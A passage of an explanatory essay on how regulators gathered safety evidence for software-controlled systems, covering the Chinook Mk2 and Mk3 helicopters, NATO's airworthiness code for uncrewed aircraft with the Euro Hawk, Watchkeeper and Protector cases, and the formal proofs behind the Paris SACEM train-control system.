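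The ministry's test establishment at Boscombe Down, an airfield in Wiltshire, ran trials to assess the aircraft and gave advice. A project team then built the safety case, and a senior official, the Controller Aircraft, signed a release stating the limits within which the aircraft was fit to fly. Boscombe Down therefore had no veto, as the ministry later stressed to Parliament.

### What the static analysis found

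Boscombe Down normally verified safety-critical software by static analysis, which the interim Defence Standard 00-55 had made compulsory in 1991. Analysts establish what each path through the code does and compare the result with the specification. In an engine controller, for example, they might check what fuel flow each path commands if a temperature sensor fails. They also trace each requirement to the code. Boscombe Down's superintendent of engineering systems wrote that the method used "formidable mathematics" but could reveal only what a reader could in principle have seen in the code and its documents.

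The ministry gave the work to EDS, a software services company. EDS stopped after 17% of the code because it was finding so many anomalies. An anomaly is a query and not necessarily a bug, since the programmers may have a good answer. EDS sorted the anomalies into categories and considered any in categories one and two serious.

Several totals have circulated since, and they count different things. Some come from the superintendent's memo of 30 September 1993, and others from the EDS report described in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty*.

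| Number | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 174 | Category one (21) and category two (153) anomalies in the code | Boscombe Down memo |
| 74 | Category one (35) and category two (39) anomalies in the documentation | Boscombe Down memo |
| 249 | Category one and two anomalies altogether | EDS report |
| About 320 | Anomalies in the main lane (about 240) and the backup lane (about 80) | EDS report |
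| About 150 | Anomalies in tracing the documentation | EDS report |

The memo's two figures add up to 248, so they almost certainly cover the same findings as the EDS total of 249. The last two rows come to about 470, presumably because they include less serious categories.

The superintendent thought that one anomaly in category one and three to five in category two would have been more reasonable. The whole program had 16,254 lines. If the 17% refers to lines, EDS had examined about 2,800 of them and found about one serious anomaly in the code per 16 lines.

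The superintendent called one anomaly "positively dangerous", a phrase that campaigners and newspapers have since applied to the whole aircraft. The code used one kind of memory address where the processor's documentation called for another, and it worked only because of an undocumented feature of the chip. EDS worried that the manufacturer might change that feature in a later batch and that FADEC could then go wrong. Hawker Siddeley, which had written the software, replied that the code behaved correctly. That may well have been true of the chips then in use, but it did not address later ones.

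Hawker Siddeley also answered the other queries. EDS judged many of the answers adequate but was dissatisfied with some, because every reply implied that neither the code nor the documents needed changing. EDS also warned that readers who would be concerned by each serious anomaly in a well-written program start to tolerate anomalies when faced with hundreds of them.

Testing could not make up for the failed analysis. All versions of FADEC together had run for less than 100,000 hours, nearly all of it on development versions, some of which were not direct ancestors of the production software. The superintendent disqualified the hours on development versions for the same reason that SW01 later required all evidence to come from one known version. Less than 100 relevant hours remained, which the superintendent called more than five orders of magnitude too few. By the formula given earlier,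 even 100 hours without a failure would support only a claim of less than three failures per 100 hours.

The superintendent also held that nobody can quantify the risk from software, because its errors do not occur at random. Butler and Finelli argued the opposite in the same year, reasoning that inputs arrive at random. The disagreement made no practical difference to FADEC, since neither view offered a way to get a usable number from 100 hours. Boscombe Down concluded that it could not recommend release and that the software urgently needed rewriting.

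### Release with limits

The ministry released the Mk2 anyway. On 9 November 1993 the Controller Aircraft, Sir Donald Spiers, issued an interim release, and the RAF's own authorisation followed shortly afterwards. Whether the ministry had ignored Boscombe Down depends on which piece of advice one means. It did not wait for a rewrite. But Boscombe Down had also suggested ways to reduce what it called the "unquantifiable risk", and Philip and colleagues found that Spiers made all of them mandatory:

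- Crews had to test the engines' overspeed protection before flight.
- They had to land as soon as possible if an engine switched itself to the backup lane or behaved oddly.
- The helicopter could weigh no more than 18 tonnes, so that it could still land if one engine failed.
- It could not fly in cloud or fog below 4°C until icing trials were complete.

In a covering letter, Boscombe Down's chief superintendent acknowledged that refusing to recommend the software would "cause you a problem", because going back to the Mk1's engine control looked impractical. The superintendent promised to keep looking for ways to limit the risk and asked for any software rewrite to be done early, while the fleet was flying least.

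The weight limit helped if one engine failed, but both engines depended on the same software design, so a fault in it might affect both at once. The instruction to land helped only if the crew had time and somewhere to land.

The Mk2 soon had engine problems in service. Boscombe Down's helicopter test squadron reviewed them in a letter of 2 June 1994, which Computer Weekly's *Chinook crash* (2009) prints in full. On the ground, two engines had flamed out when crews selected the backup lane, and another had sped up uncontrollably. In May, an engine had overheated at least three times in flight and needed a new power turbine. Investigators repeatedly recorded "no fault found". The squadron wrote that the previously unquantifiable risk was "now much more clearly defined and is, at present, unacceptable". It refused to authorise further trial flights and wanted the RAF to stop operating the Mk2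 until there was an explanation.

Days later, an RAF officer complained in a draft memo that Boscombe Down's stance contrasted sharply with the efforts of the front line, according to Campaign4Change, a campaigning journalist's blog. In 2010 Air Chief Marshal Stephen Dalton said that the software issues had been well known and that the operating instructions had taken account of them.

Later events partly support both sides. Boscombe Down resumed trials in October 1994, after the manufacturers had answered its questions, and asked for no further operating limits. This suggests that the squadron's June verdict was not final. But the manufacturer produced an updated version of the software, and the Mk2 did not receive its full release until September 1998, almost five years after the interim one.

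### The Mull of Kintyre crash

On the evening of 2 June 1994, the date of the squadron's letter, Chinook Mk2 ZD576 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland. The crash killed all 29 people on board, four crew and 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence services. Nobody has established why it crashed. The helicopter carried no voice or data recorder, and fire severely damaged much of the wreckage.

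The civilian engineer who examined the wreckage found signs that both engines had been working normally. He found no malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, except possibly a fault in the radar altimeter, but he could not verify that the aircraft had been serviceable. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the crew had most probably chosen too slow a climb, and found nobody negligent. Two senior officers who reviewed its report then declared both pilots negligent "to a gross degree", although RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever".

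In 2000 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that the incomplete data from the wreckage did not conclusively rule out a technical malfunction. The 2011 review by Philip and colleagues recommended setting aside the finding against the pilots, and the government did so. The reviewers held that the cause was unknown and that missing evidence could not count towards negligence, but they did not blame the software. Similarly, Boscombe Down's failure to verify the FADEC software is a good reason to have worried about it, but does not show that it failed on that flight.

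The dispute has moved from the pilots to what the ministry disclosed. The Chinook Justice Campaign, the bereaved families' group, wants a judge-led inquiry and the release of papers the state has sealed until 2094. The government refused, calling the crash "a tragic accident" that six inquiries had already examined (MyFinanceReporter, *Chinook Justice Campaign Escalates Fight for Public Inquiry After 30 Years*, 2025). The campaign filed for judicial review in September 2025.

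In June 2026 Sir Liam Fox, the defence secretary who had commissioned the 2011 review, wrote to the prime minister that the ministry might have withheld vital information from the review. According to Channel 4 News' *Chinook crash* (2026), Fox mentions warnings about airworthiness going back to 1988 and a legal dispute with the engine manufacturer over the quality of the FADEC software. The ministry declined to comment while the court case continued. If Fox is right, the review's account of how the Mk2 was released may need correcting, and much of the history above relies on that account.

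On 13 July 2026 the High Court considered whether the families' case could go ahead. The government argued that the families had come too late, according to their side in Morning Star's *MoD ‘cannot be allowed to win’ over Chinook crash inquiry, say families* (2026). Baker (2026) reported in *Chinook families urge Labour MPs at party conference to press PM* that by September the families feared the ministry would soon present its own internal review to Parliament. In late October the Chinook Justice Campaign wrote in *Andy Burnham supported us before becoming PM* (2026) that it was still waiting for answers to 335 questions.

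### The Mk3 and the missing source code

In July 1995 the ministry decided that eight of the 14 new Chinooks it was buying should be an enhanced model, the Mk3, for special forces. They would have longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. The eight were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998.

The displays for the new equipment did not fit into the existing cockpit. The Royal Netherlands Air Force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, which would have solved the problem but exceeded the budget. The ministry instead chose a hybrid that combined parts of the old analogue cockpit with new digital systems. The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), from Parliament's spending watchdog, traces most of the later trouble to that choice and the contract that went with it.

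The contract did not require anyone to analyse the avionics software's code and documentation against British defence standards. Officials thought this unnecessary. The systems and displays were based on the Dutch ones, so officials expected to build a safety case on similarity. A product's good record can be evidence for a new product that is nearly the same. But no other Chinook had the hybrid cockpit, and software that behaves well with one set of instruments may behave differently with another. The argument from similarity failed, and the ministry had not arranged for any other evidence.

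The MoD then lacked the means to produce such evidence. Static analysis of the kind EDS had done on FADEC requires source code, the human-readable version of a program. The ill-defined contract had prevented "easy access" to it, according to the UK Parliament Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). Army Technology reported that Boeing refused to hand over the code. A buyer who asks for source code before signing can choose another supplier if refused. After delivery, the customer cannot do without the code, and the supplier has little reason to part with it cheaply.

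One of the main avionics contractors eventually offered access to some software data. The National Audit Office warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might still fail, because the older cockpit software did not suit the techniques for confirming that a design is robust. EDS had already been unable to verify the Mk2's FADEC software, even with access to the code.

The ministry had accepted all eight helicopters from the contractor by December 2001. They met the contract, and in places exceeded it, but could not enter service because nobody could show that the flight instruments met the required standards. The ministry allowed them to fly only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where the pilot could navigate by looking outside. This restricted them to limited flight trials. Edward Leigh, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, said that the ministry "might as well have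 bought eight turkeys", according to Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004).

This was an extreme case of a common failing. The National Audit Office reported in *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000) that the acceptance criteria in a third of the contracts it examined did not fully reflect what the forces had asked for. It found that matching the two was even harder when the ministry bought from abroad.

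### Fix to Field and the return to an older design

In 2004 the auditors reported that another £127 million would make the Mk3s at least as capable as the Mk2s by mid-2007. The ministry's plan to get the enhanced helicopters into operation became known as Fix to Field. New operational requirements and hard bargaining with the suppliers slowed it, and the Public Accounts Committee described five years of "protracted negotiation and slow decision making".

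By then British troops were fighting in Afghanistan and short of helicopters. In March 2007 the ministry cancelled Fix to Field and decided to convert the Mk3s to roughly the standard of the existing Mk2 fleet, which it called reversion. The aircraft would lose much of what had made them special, but the ministry would get them two years sooner. It also already knew how to accept the Mk2 configuration, although the Mk2 had itself entered service without accepted software evidence.

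The National Audit Office found in its 2008 report that reversion would have been unnecessary if the ministry had moved faster on Fix to Field, and that officials had chosen reversion hastily, without the analysis usual for such a large investment. Fix to Field would have cost £85 million more, but the auditors considered it "well planned, technically mature, and affordable", according to FlightGlobal. The defence minister Baroness Taylor replied in the Ministry of Defence's *MoD responds to NAO report on Chinook MK3 helicopters* (2008) that reversion would get more Chinooks to Afghanistan in the shortest time.

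The total cost was about £422 million, or about £53 million per helicopter, compared with the £32 million originally planned. Deliveries were due to begin in mid-2009, more than ten years after the first in-service date.

### What releasing and grounding each cost

The ministry had more evidence against the FADEC software, which it allowed to fly, than against the Mk3's avionics software, which it grounded. EDS had read part of the FADEC code and thought it badly written, which is some evidence of danger because careless programmers tend to leave faults. Nobody had found comparable problems in the Mk3's software, which may have been excellent.

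The two decisions differed mainly because the ministry had different alternatives. In 1993 it was already withdrawing its Mk1s for conversion, and it depended on helicopters in Northern Ireland, where most troops had travelled by air since a terrorist attack on an army bus in 1988. Grounding the Mk2 might have put soldiers back on the roads. In 2001 the Mk2s could keep flying while the Mk3s sat in storage. In November 2000 the Public Accounts Committee had also criticised the Mk2's acceptance into service, which may have made officials warier a year later, though this is conjecture.

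Operating limits also worked differently for the two aircraft. A pilot who stays out of cloud and flies by looking out of the window does not need the Mk3's displays, so restricting the Mk3 to such flying removed the dependence on unproven software, but also removed most of the helicopter's usefulness. No limit could remove the Mk2's dependence on FADEC, because FADEC controls the engines and a Chinook cannot fly without them. The Mk2's restrictions could only make a failure less likely or easier to survive.

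Special forces flying remained risky while the Mk3s were grounded, because the missions continued in other aircraft. From 2002 the ministry fitted a night-flying package to some modified Mk2s, a stopgap that the auditors called imperfect. The Public Accounts Committee said that this decision "had been linked to two crashes", according to the press report *Chinooks delay 'endangers lives'*. A link does not establish that the decision caused the crashes, and the ministry replied that the committee's report contained nothing new. But a full account of the grounding would have to include the danger of flying the substitute aircraft as well as the financial cost.

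The ministry also learned more from flying the Mk2 than from storing the Mk3. By June 1994, incident reports from the Mk2's service flying had left the test squadron feeling able to judge a risk that had been unquantifiable, but gathering that evidence put the people on board at risk. The stored Mk3s endangered nobody but built up no service record, so by 2007, after six years of ownership, the ministry had almost no flying experience to make up for the missing analysis.

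## Certifying uncrewed military aircraft before a code existed

Unlike a Chinook, an uncrewed aircraft can build up a flying record without putting a crew at risk, and if it crashes into an empty sea, nobody dies. Even so, Britain and Germany, which ordered large uncrewed aircraft in 2005 and 2007, had great trouble approving them. An airworthiness code sets the design requirements that an aircraft type must meet before a regulator certifies it. The established codes were written for aircraft with a pilot on board, and NATO issued its first code for large uncrewed aircraft in 2009, after both countries had signed their contracts.

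### What the older codes took for granted

A pilot's last protection against a mid-air collision is to look out of the window and steer clear, which aviation rules call "see and avoid". MITRE, a research organisation that advises the US government, found it unclear whether American flight rules allowed sensors to replace the pilot's eyes. If they did not, the US Air Force could not get approval through the normal civil process until the rules changed, however well its sensors worked. As a fallback, MITRE suggested that the air force write its own standard and then ask the civil regulator for a waiver or an exemption.

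An uncrewed aircraft also depends on a radio link. Britain's Watchkeeper, a surveillance aircraft weighing up to 500 kg, is typical. Its onboard computer has full authority over the flying controls, and the operators on the ground can only send it commands, according to the Defence Safety Authority's official inquiry into one of the Watchkeeper crashes, *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019). If the link fails, the aircraft has to continue without its operators, a situation that codes for crewed aircraft did not need to cover.

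The codes also treat any crash of a crewed aircraft as catastrophic, because it will probably kill the people inside. But when an uncrewed aircraft crashes, the harm depends on who is underneath, so the same engine failure might kill several people in a town and nobody on a moor. The harm also depends on the aircraft's weight and speed. NATO's (2014) companion code for light uncrewed aircraft relaxes some requirements below an impact energy of 66 joules, at which a blow to an unprotected person should not be fatal. A half-kilogram drone reaches that energy at about 58 km/h, while a fully loaded Watchkeeper at top speed has about 9,000 times as much.

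### What NATO borrowed and what it added

The code for large aircraft, NATO's standardisation agreement (STANAG) 4671, covers fixed-wing military aircraft weighing 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly share airspace with other traffic. NATO had a draft by March 2007 and issued the first edition on 3 September 2009.

NATO took most of its airworthiness code for uncrewed military aircraft from CS-23, the European code for light crewed aeroplanes, and kept the paragraph numbers. The requirements for structure, engines and flying qualities carried over with modest changes. Others, such as those for oxygen supplies and ditching equipment, were marked "not applicable". NATO aimed for a minimum level of airworthiness as close as practicable to that of a comparable crewed aircraft.

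The code has two new parts, one on the data link and one on the control station. No single failure in the link may lead to a forced landing or anything worse. If the link fails completely, an alarm must alert the crew and the aircraft must try to reconnect by itself. The aircraft also needs an emergency recovery capability. It could fly automatically to a site clear of people, return towards its base until it regains the link, or end the flight at once, but not by blowing up in the air.

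NATO also rewrote the definitions of severity, which determine how rare each failure has to be:

| Severity | Worst credible outcome of the failure |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Uncontrolled flight or crash that could kill someone |
| Hazardous | Controlled descent or forced landing that may destroy the aircraft but should kill nobody |
| Major | Emergency landing on a site chosen in advance, with no serious injury expected |

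A manufacturer can make a failure less severe without making it less likely. An engine failure is catastrophic if the aircraft then falls at random, but may be only major if the aircraft can always glide to an empty field.

Each type of catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a million flight hours. By the formula given earlier, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three million hours without such a failure, so the maker has to rely mainly on analysis. If the state of the art does not allow the target to be met, the maker may instead show that all catastrophic failures together occur no more than once in 100,000 hours and that the design uses well-proven methods. If the maker cannot show that either, the national authority decides case by case. It can restrict how the aircraft flies, or accept a weaker target because the aircraft is too light or slow to do much harm.

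The code does not cover see and avoid, which NATO considered mainly an operational matter despite calling it a key issue for uncrewed flight. It also excludes deliberate jamming of the link, crew training, and any flight in which the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do. NATO warned that the code might not be sufficient for novel or very complex designs. DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, accepts that the code may not be a sufficient basis for a safe design in some cases, and publishes supplements to it.

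### Alternatives and waivers in Britain

Britain's Military Aviation Authority regulates all defence flying. Under its statement of principles, *MAA01*, each rule has separate layers. The regulation uses "shall" and is mandatory. The acceptable means of compliance uses "should" and describes one way, but not the only way, to meet the regulation. Guidance material adds explanation. NATO's code has a similar structure, with requirements in one book and acceptable means of compliance in another.

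Suppose a regulation required the crew to keep control of an uncrewed aircraft throughout its flight, and the acceptable means of compliance was to fit two independent radio links. A manufacturer might propose one link and a computer that brings the aircraft home if the link fails. The Military Aviation Authority's procedures, *MAA03*, would allow this as an alternative means of compliance if it did not increase the risk to life. The applicant would have to supply evidence that it maintained an equivalent level of safety, and the accountable person would have to endorse it.

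If the risk to life is higher, or the applicant cannot meet the regulation at all, the applicant can ask for a temporary waiver or a permanent exemption. The person responsible for the task must then accept that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the senior officer or manager accountable for the flying must accept that it is tolerable. The application needs a detailed risk assessment, and past experience can be used only to support the plan to reduce the risk. The authority normally aims to answer within 30 working days of receiving all the information. An applicant who does not qualify even for a waiver can ask the defence secretary to agree to another course of action.

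Organisations can choose how to satisfy a regulation, but they must themselves prove that they have satisfied it, even if they follow the published means of compliance. This makes alternative methods hard to use for new technology. For example, to show that one radio link and a sophisticated computer are as safe as two links, a manufacturer must know roughly how safe both arrangements are. If it does not know, it can apply for a waiver, but it still needs evidence of an acceptable level of safety, and a named person must take responsibility for the extra risk.

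### Restricted flying as a substitute for evidence

An authority can allow flying before it has full evidence by controlling where the aircraft goes. Segregated airspace, from which other traffic is absent, removes most of the need to see and avoid. Limits on overflight protect people on the ground, and simple arithmetic shows how much. If an aircraft crashes $\lambda$ times per flight hour, its wreckage covers an area $A$, and $\rho$ people live on each unit of land below, the number of people it hits per flight hour is roughly

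$$H = \lambda A \rho.$$

Take an aircraft that crashes once in 1,000 hours and scatters wreckage over 100 square metres. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it would hit one person every 2,000 flight hours on average. Over countryside with five people per square kilometre, it would hit one every two million hours. To be as safe over the city, it would have to crash only once in a million hours. The restriction reduces the danger as much as a thousandfold improvement in reliability would, and nobody has to prove the reliability. (The sum ignores buildings, which would shelter some people.)

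Restricted flights provide more useful evidence about uncrewed aircraft than they did about the Mk3 Chinook, whose permitted flights could reveal little about its unproven displays. An uncrewed aircraft uses the same flight control software over the sea as over a city, so flights over the sea can expose the software's faults while endangering few people.

### Euro Hawk

In January 2007 Germany signed a $559 million contract to put a German sensor system into the Global Hawk, an existing American uncrewed aircraft that flies at very high altitude. Germany needed the new aircraft, called Euro Hawk, to replace its ageing Breguet Atlantics, which intercepted radio and radar signals. It planned to buy one demonstrator and four production aircraft.

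The demonstrator flew under a provisional approval, which could not support regular service. A later paper of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, says the ministry dropped the four production aircraft in May 2013 because of problems with approval for civil airspace. AIN's *Germany Cancels Further Euro Hawk Procurement* (2013) reported that the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, told parliament, "Better an end with horror than a horror without end." In the Bundestag's *Beschaffung der hochfliegenden Spionagedrohne Triton durch die Bundeswehr*, the government put spending since 2007 at about €681 million, including the sensor system and seven test flights. Preparing to resume the test flights cost another €23.6 million.

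German certifiers wanted documents showing how the American manufacturer had designed and tested the aircraft. Spatz says in *Euro Hawk*, a statement from a party in the governing coalition, that the American partners either could not produce the documents or were not allowed to send them under US rules. Somebody would have had to recreate the evidence afterwards, at great cost. Spatz had a political interest in blaming decisions made before de Maizière took office in 2011, but the explanation is plausible. It also resembles the case of the Mk3 Chinook, whose buyer had likewise failed to secure the design evidence before signing.

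The ministry was slow to act on the problem. According to a question in the Bundestag's *Fragen gemäß Nummer 15 der Richtlinien für die Fragestunde* (2013), it recognised at the end of 2011 that certifying the production aircraft would be difficult. Shephard Media's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures* reports that an auditor, Angelika Bauch, told the parliamentary inquiry that "project controls did not work" and that the ministry should have reassessed the programme in 2011. The provisional approval may have contributed to the delay, since it let the sensor work continue while certification of the production aircraft remained unresolved.

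### Watchkeeper

Britain gave the French-owned company Thales the contract for the Watchkeeper uncrewed aircraft in 2005 and expected a first operational capability by June 2010. The Defence Safety Authority attributes the delay in reaching that capability partly to software certification and partly to faults in the technical manuals and training material. From April 2010, contractors flew the aircraft from West Wales Airport under military test permits, which set out what flying was allowed and on what conditions. The army received its initial release to service on 28 February 2014.

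Watchkeeper reached Afghanistan that August, shortly before British troops withdrew. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Watchkeepers* (2015) reports that three aircraft flew a total of 146 hours there and that most of the fleet was in storage the following summer.

The crashes began in the same year, in October 2014, when an aircraft's computer registered a landing during final approach and pitched the aircraft into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. A pilot on board would have known that the aircraft had not landed. Another aircraft crashed at Boscombe Down in November 2015, after which the army moved its training flights to Ascension Island. Two more were lost over Cardigan Bay, off Wales, in February and March 2017. In the February crash, ice in the airspeed probe disrupted the flight control system and the aircraft stalled. Janes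 reported that Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works".

According to Army Technology (2024), the fleet had flown close to 4,000 hours and lost eight aircraft by November 2024, or about one every 500 hours. Some of those crashes could not have killed anyone, so they would not count as catastrophic under NATO's code. Even if only one of the eight counted, the rate would be about 25 times the code's fallback limit of one in 100,000 hours.

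Restricted flying exposed a fault in Watchkeeper's landing logic and a vulnerability to icing while the aircraft was away from busy airspace. It could not have shown that Watchkeeper was reliable enough to fly without restrictions, because even 4,000 hours without a crash would have supported only a claim that it would crash less than once in about 1,300 hours.

The programme had cost £1.35 billion by 2023. Army Technology puts the early estimate at £700 million, while UNITED24 Media's *UK drops Watchkeeper drone transfer to Ukraine over cost and combat limits* puts it at £800 million. In November 2024 the government announced that it would retire the remaining 46 aircraft, saying that technology had overtaken them and not citing safety evidence. According to RUSI's *Replacing Watchkeeper*, a minister argued that the war in Ukraine had shown such aircraft could not survive in combat. The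 government first set the retirement date at March 2025, but FlightGlobal later reported that some aircraft might serve until 2027.

### Protector

Protector is the RAF's version of the MQ-9B, made by the American company General Atomics. The company aimed for a type certificate, a regulator's formal approval of the design, from the start of its work on the MQ-9B in January 2014, according to Aerospace Facts' *United Kingdom certifies Protector remotely piloted aircraft* (2025). It adapted its existing MQ-9A to meet the second edition of STANAG 4671. Airframer lists lightning and fire protection, anti-icing systems, a fatigue-tolerant structure, and flight-critical software written to the civil standard DO-178C.

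The first Protector flew in Britain in November 2023. The ministry told Janes (2023) that the aircraft needed its military certificate before it could operate as required across the country, and that it hoped to get one in 2024. The Military Aviation Authority issued the certificate on 29 April 2025. According to the manufacturer's account in ADS Advance's *UK issues MTC for RAF's Protector RG Mk1* (2025), the certificate was the first of its kind for a large uncrewed aircraft and allows flight without geographic restrictions, including over populous areas.

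The aircraft needs a release to service as well as the certificate before it can enter service. Protector was still in its test and evaluation programme when it first landed away from its home base, on 12 May 2025. NATO's code does not cover collision avoidance, so the aircraft also needs separate approval for how it operates alongside other air traffic.

### How much the code explains

Britain and Germany ordered the two troubled aircraft before the code existed, and General Atomics began the successful one, Protector, afterwards. Those dates alone make the code look decisive. The best evidence that it mattered is the change from the MQ-9A to the MQ-9B, because the manufacturer and the basic aircraft stayed the same. From the code, General Atomics knew what to add and what to prove while it could still alter the design. But the code's effect is hard to separate from the quality of the aircraft,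 since Protector is better partly because it was designed to a code.

The code had much less to do with Euro Hawk's cancellation. The code's first edition came out more than three years earlier but could not save the project, because Germany lacked the design evidence needed to show compliance with any code. NATO itself had warned that older designs might not comply. A contract guaranteeing access to the American documents, or an early check on whether US rules allowed their export, would probably have helped Germany more.

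Watchkeeper falls somewhere in between, because Britain already had some design requirements for uncrewed aircraft in 2005. NATO lists a set from May 2002 among the sources for its code. An agreed international code might have settled arguments over software sooner, but it might not have prevented the icing crash. The first edition of NATO's code requires tests of ice protection only if the maker wants certification for icing conditions. Felton criticised the people responsible for not understanding their aircraft well enough, which a code cannot fix.

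Besides the code, General Atomics had an earlier model to build on and its own design data, and it had chosen certification as a goal before the design was fixed. Even so, it took more than eleven years to get from the start of the MQ-9B to the British certificate.

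## The first software-controlled trains in Paris

Euro Hawk failed partly because Germany could not get evidence from the manufacturer. In the 1980s the Paris transport operator RATP faced a more basic problem with SACEM, a system that supervised train speeds on the RER A suburban line, because nobody in French railways had an established way to show that safety software worked. RATP and its suppliers eventually used mathematical proof. RATP then paid to turn the technique into an industrial tool and required its next supplier to use it.

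### Why RATP wanted closer trains

The RER A was the most overloaded line in the Paris network. Drivers followed trackside signals, and trains ran two and a half minutes apart. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) describes SACEM's main purpose as cutting the interval to two minutes. That allows 30 trains an hour instead of 24, and the extra capacity meant Paris did not have to build another line.

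Closer spacing also removes some of the margin for error. At a steady 72 km/h, cutting the interval between trains by 30 seconds would bring each train 600 metres closer to the one in front. SACEM's onboard computer calculates the highest safe speed from the position of the train ahead and applies the emergency brake if the driver exceeds it. If the program places the train ahead too far along the track, or underestimates its own train's speed, it will let the train run too fast to stop in time.

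### At least as safe as before

Under the French railway criterion GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*), a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. European rail risk rules later adopted a similar comparison. Because the comparison is of overall safety, a new system can be worse in one respect if it is better in another. SACEM, for example, would protect passengers from drivers who missed a signal but would expose them to programming mistakes.

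Making that trade requires knowing the size of both risks. If drivers on the old line made ten dangerous mistakes in some period and SACEM would have caught nine of them, the software could cause up to nine dangerous failures in the same period without making the line less safe. This assumes that the failures were no more harmful than the mistakes, though with trains running closer together they might well be. The railway could estimate the risk from drivers' mistakes from its records, but it had no records of the software's failures.

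Engineers knew how the older equipment failed. A signalling relay, for example, can use gravity to open its contacts when the current stops, which turns the signal red. In *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (1994), Dehbonei and Mejia, of the manufacturer GEC Alsthom, considered the safety procedures for such equipment "fully mastered" but found no similar procedures for computers. A program does not naturally fail in the safe direction, since a mistake can as easily make a speed limit too high as too low.

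### Checking the hardware with arithmetic

SACEM's developers dealt with hardware faults and programming mistakes separately. To detect hardware faults, they used a coded processor, a standard microprocessor that handles its data in a form that reveals errors.

In a simplified version, the computer stores every number multiplied by 97. It stores 20 as 1,940 and 15 as 1,455, and adding them gives 3,395, which is 97 times 35. If an electrical fault flips one bit and turns 3,395 into 3,331, the result is no longer a multiple of 97, so a check detects the fault and the train can brake. Flipping a single bit always changes a number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 97. Damage that changes the number more randomly would escape the check about once in 97 times, and a larger multiplier makes that rarer.

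This check alone would miss a processor that added the wrong two numbers, or used an old value instead of a new one, because those numbers are also multiples of 97. Coded processors therefore also give each variable its own signature and a time stamp.

But if a programmer has written the wrong formula for braking distance, the coded processor will calculate the wrong answer flawlessly.

### Testing and the first proofs

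RATP's team devised 600 operating scenarios for SACEM, checked that they covered the transitions between the system's states, and ran simulations and track tests. The scenarios exposed many problems in the specification, especially in what the system should do when part of it had failed.

Accounts of why the project turned to proof differ slightly. Pierre Chapront, a signalling manager at GEC Alsthom, told Craigen and colleagues that he had made the initial decision himself because it would be impossible to test such a new system exhaustively. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), an RATP manager's account, reports that RATP came to doubt testing when track trials revealed unsafe behaviour after the validation stage had ended. Both accounts can be true, because the supplier seems to have begun the proofs and RATP, at first somewhat sceptical of them, then demanded a second,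 more thorough round.

The first round used a technique devised by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. The analyst attaches two statements to each procedure, one about what must be true before it runs and one about what will be true afterwards. For example, if a procedure receives the correct distance to the train ahead, it must return a speed from which the train can stop within that distance. The analyst then proves that whenever the first statement is true, the second will be true after the code runs. The team proved 111 procedures in the train software and 21 in the trackside software, largely by hand. GEC Alsthom found the technique "very cumbersome", but it revealed bugs, some of them dangerous.

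The proof could also confirm a mistake in the code, because the analysts worked from the code as well as from detailed specifications and could copy the mistake into their statement of what the code should do. Nobody knew whether the separately proved parts were consistent with one another.

RATP therefore asked the developers to "validate the validation". A team of ten wrote a new formal specification, starting from what the whole system should do and working down towards the code. Other analysts worked upwards from the statements already proved, and the two efforts met in the middle. Jean-Raymond Abrial, the computer scientist who had initiated the specification language Z, took part. The suppliers report that the team used Abrial's newer B method, while RATP mentions Z.

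Craigen and colleagues report 15 to 20 differences between the new specification and the earlier work. In *B : Une méthode de développement de logiciels sûrs*, Pelhate (2001), an RATP engineer, counts about 20 design or coding errors and says the work delayed the opening by a year. In *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, Dmitrieva (2014) counts ten unsafe bugs that the test-based process had missed. These figures probably overlap, with Dmitrieva's ten being the dangerous ones among the 20 or so.

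### What the evidence cost

Craigen and colleagues report that the software had 15,000 lines and that the team verified the 9,000 that were critical to safety. Bonvoisin's slides, *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2017), give more than 60,000 lines, perhaps because the lines were counted differently. The prototype took 170,000 person-hours and the commercial system another 145,000. Formal methods took 120,000 hours, or about 13 for each verified line.

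Proof and respecification together made up 54% of the validation effort, and module and functional tests made up the other 46%. GEC Alsthom saved nothing on testing, because proof was added to the tests and covered only the main functions. The company did not think formal methods had raised the total cost, but it had no figures to show this.

No existing body was set up to judge such evidence, so the authorities convened a ten-person committee with members from RATP, the national railway SNCF, the civil aviation authority and universities. SACEM entered service in August 1988, but trains kept running at the old interval of two and a half minutes until May 1989, when RATP reduced it to two minutes.

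Bonvoisin reported in 2016 that RATP had detected no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation. If SACEM's 200 trains each ran 12 hours a day, they accumulated about 23 million hours in that time. By the formula given earlier, this is strong evidence and supports a claim of less than one unsafe failure in about 7.6 million hours. The aviation target of one in a billion hours is more than a hundred times stricter.

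### Line 14 and the B method

Proving SACEM's software after it was written took a long time, and errors found so late delayed the opening. For its next big project, the driverless metro Line 14 (Météor), RATP wanted the proof to be part of the programming. In 1993 it funded the development of Atelier B, a set of software tools for the B method, and in 1995 it required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for the safety software.

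A developer using B begins with an abstract description of the data, the operations on them and an invariant, a statement that must be true in every state of the system. Dehbonei and Mejia give the example of a train that must brake whenever it exceeds its speed limit. If $v$ is the measured speed, $m$ the maximum allowed speed and $b$ the state of the emergency brake, the invariant is

$$v > m \;\Rightarrow\; b = \text{on}.$$

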